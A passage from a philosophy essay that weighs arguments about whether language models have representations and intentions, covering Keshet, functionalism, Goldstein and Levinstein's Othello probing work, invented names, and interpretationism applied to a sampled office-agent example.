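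Correcting the claim about training doesn't refute Keshet, because his main reason for the fourth premise doesn't depend on sampling. He relies on arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that symbols don't gain meaning for a system just because it manipulates them by rules. If those arguments are sound, they apply equally to a transformer that uses greedy decoding and always produces the same output for a given input, and if they fail, sampling would not rescue his conclusion. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but it doesn't follow that a system that uses random draws cannot choose.

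He also considers the functionalist reply that mental states are defined by their causal roles. He answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about the system's internal causal organisation, which can differ between two systems with the same inputs and outputs. Representations like "rabbit" are relevant to functionalism because researchers found them inside the network and changed the output by changing them.

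The claim about self-attribution is easier to test. Keshet argues that models don't stand by what they write, since a model may say in one context that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another. But if attitudes belong to a run rather than to the model, these are two agents who disagree. A single run that took both positions without trying to reconcile them would be stronger evidence for Keshet's claim. Claude's rejection of the inserted word "bread" is some evidence that a run can tell its own output from other text, though this falls well short of taking responsibility for an action.

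### Do language models have intentions at all?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take a more favourable view of what goes on inside language models, arguing that the models meet the main conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A separate program could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

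They also answer the objection that text alone cannot connect a model to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the network, so there is a causal chain from cats to the network's states. If such long chains are good enough, Keshet's comparison with a thermometer shows less than he thinks. He could still say that the chain doesn't give the states meaning for the system itself, but this requirement is hard to test because he doesn't say what would satisfy it.

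Intention requires stable dispositions to act as well as representation. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions. They say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation.

In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams and several colleagues distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is more sceptical about classifying a network's internal states as beliefs, desires or intentions according to the roles they play. It argues that "ecological worries", which concern how well such findings apply outside artificial tests, undermine the practice in standard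 cases.

Another argument that models have intentions comes from their use of language. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, argue that some outputs can be meaningful only if language models are genuine speakers. Suppose a model draws a picture, invents names for the figures in it and describes what they are doing. The names can't get their meaning from the training text, because the figures didn't exist until the model drew them. The user and the developers need not have had any intentions about the figures either. One alternative explanation is that readers supply the meaning when they interpret the description.

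Invented names are also a simple example of a sampled choice that constrains a run. If the office agent labels two drafts "Alder" and "Birch", it has to keep using the same name for the same draft, even though it might have sampled different names in another run. An agent that does this is, in a minimal sense, following a choice it has made. To show that it intends to follow that choice, we would have to see it correct a mix-up or object when a colleague swaps the labels.

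Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does. Keshet rejects it because he thinks it shows only that attributing beliefs and desires is useful for prediction. Interpretationists hold that if beliefs and desires best explain what a system does, there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

Interpretationism supports attributing intentions to the office agent's individual runs more than to its policy. It's hard to find one plan that explains 70 sends and 30 waits from the same starting point, unless the plan was to randomise. A single run may be easy to explain if the agent sends the email, records the date and prepares for the client's answer, or if it waits, reminds the user about the draft and tells the client to expect a delay. But a run that ends as soon as the agent sends the email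 gives an interpreter very little behaviour to work with.
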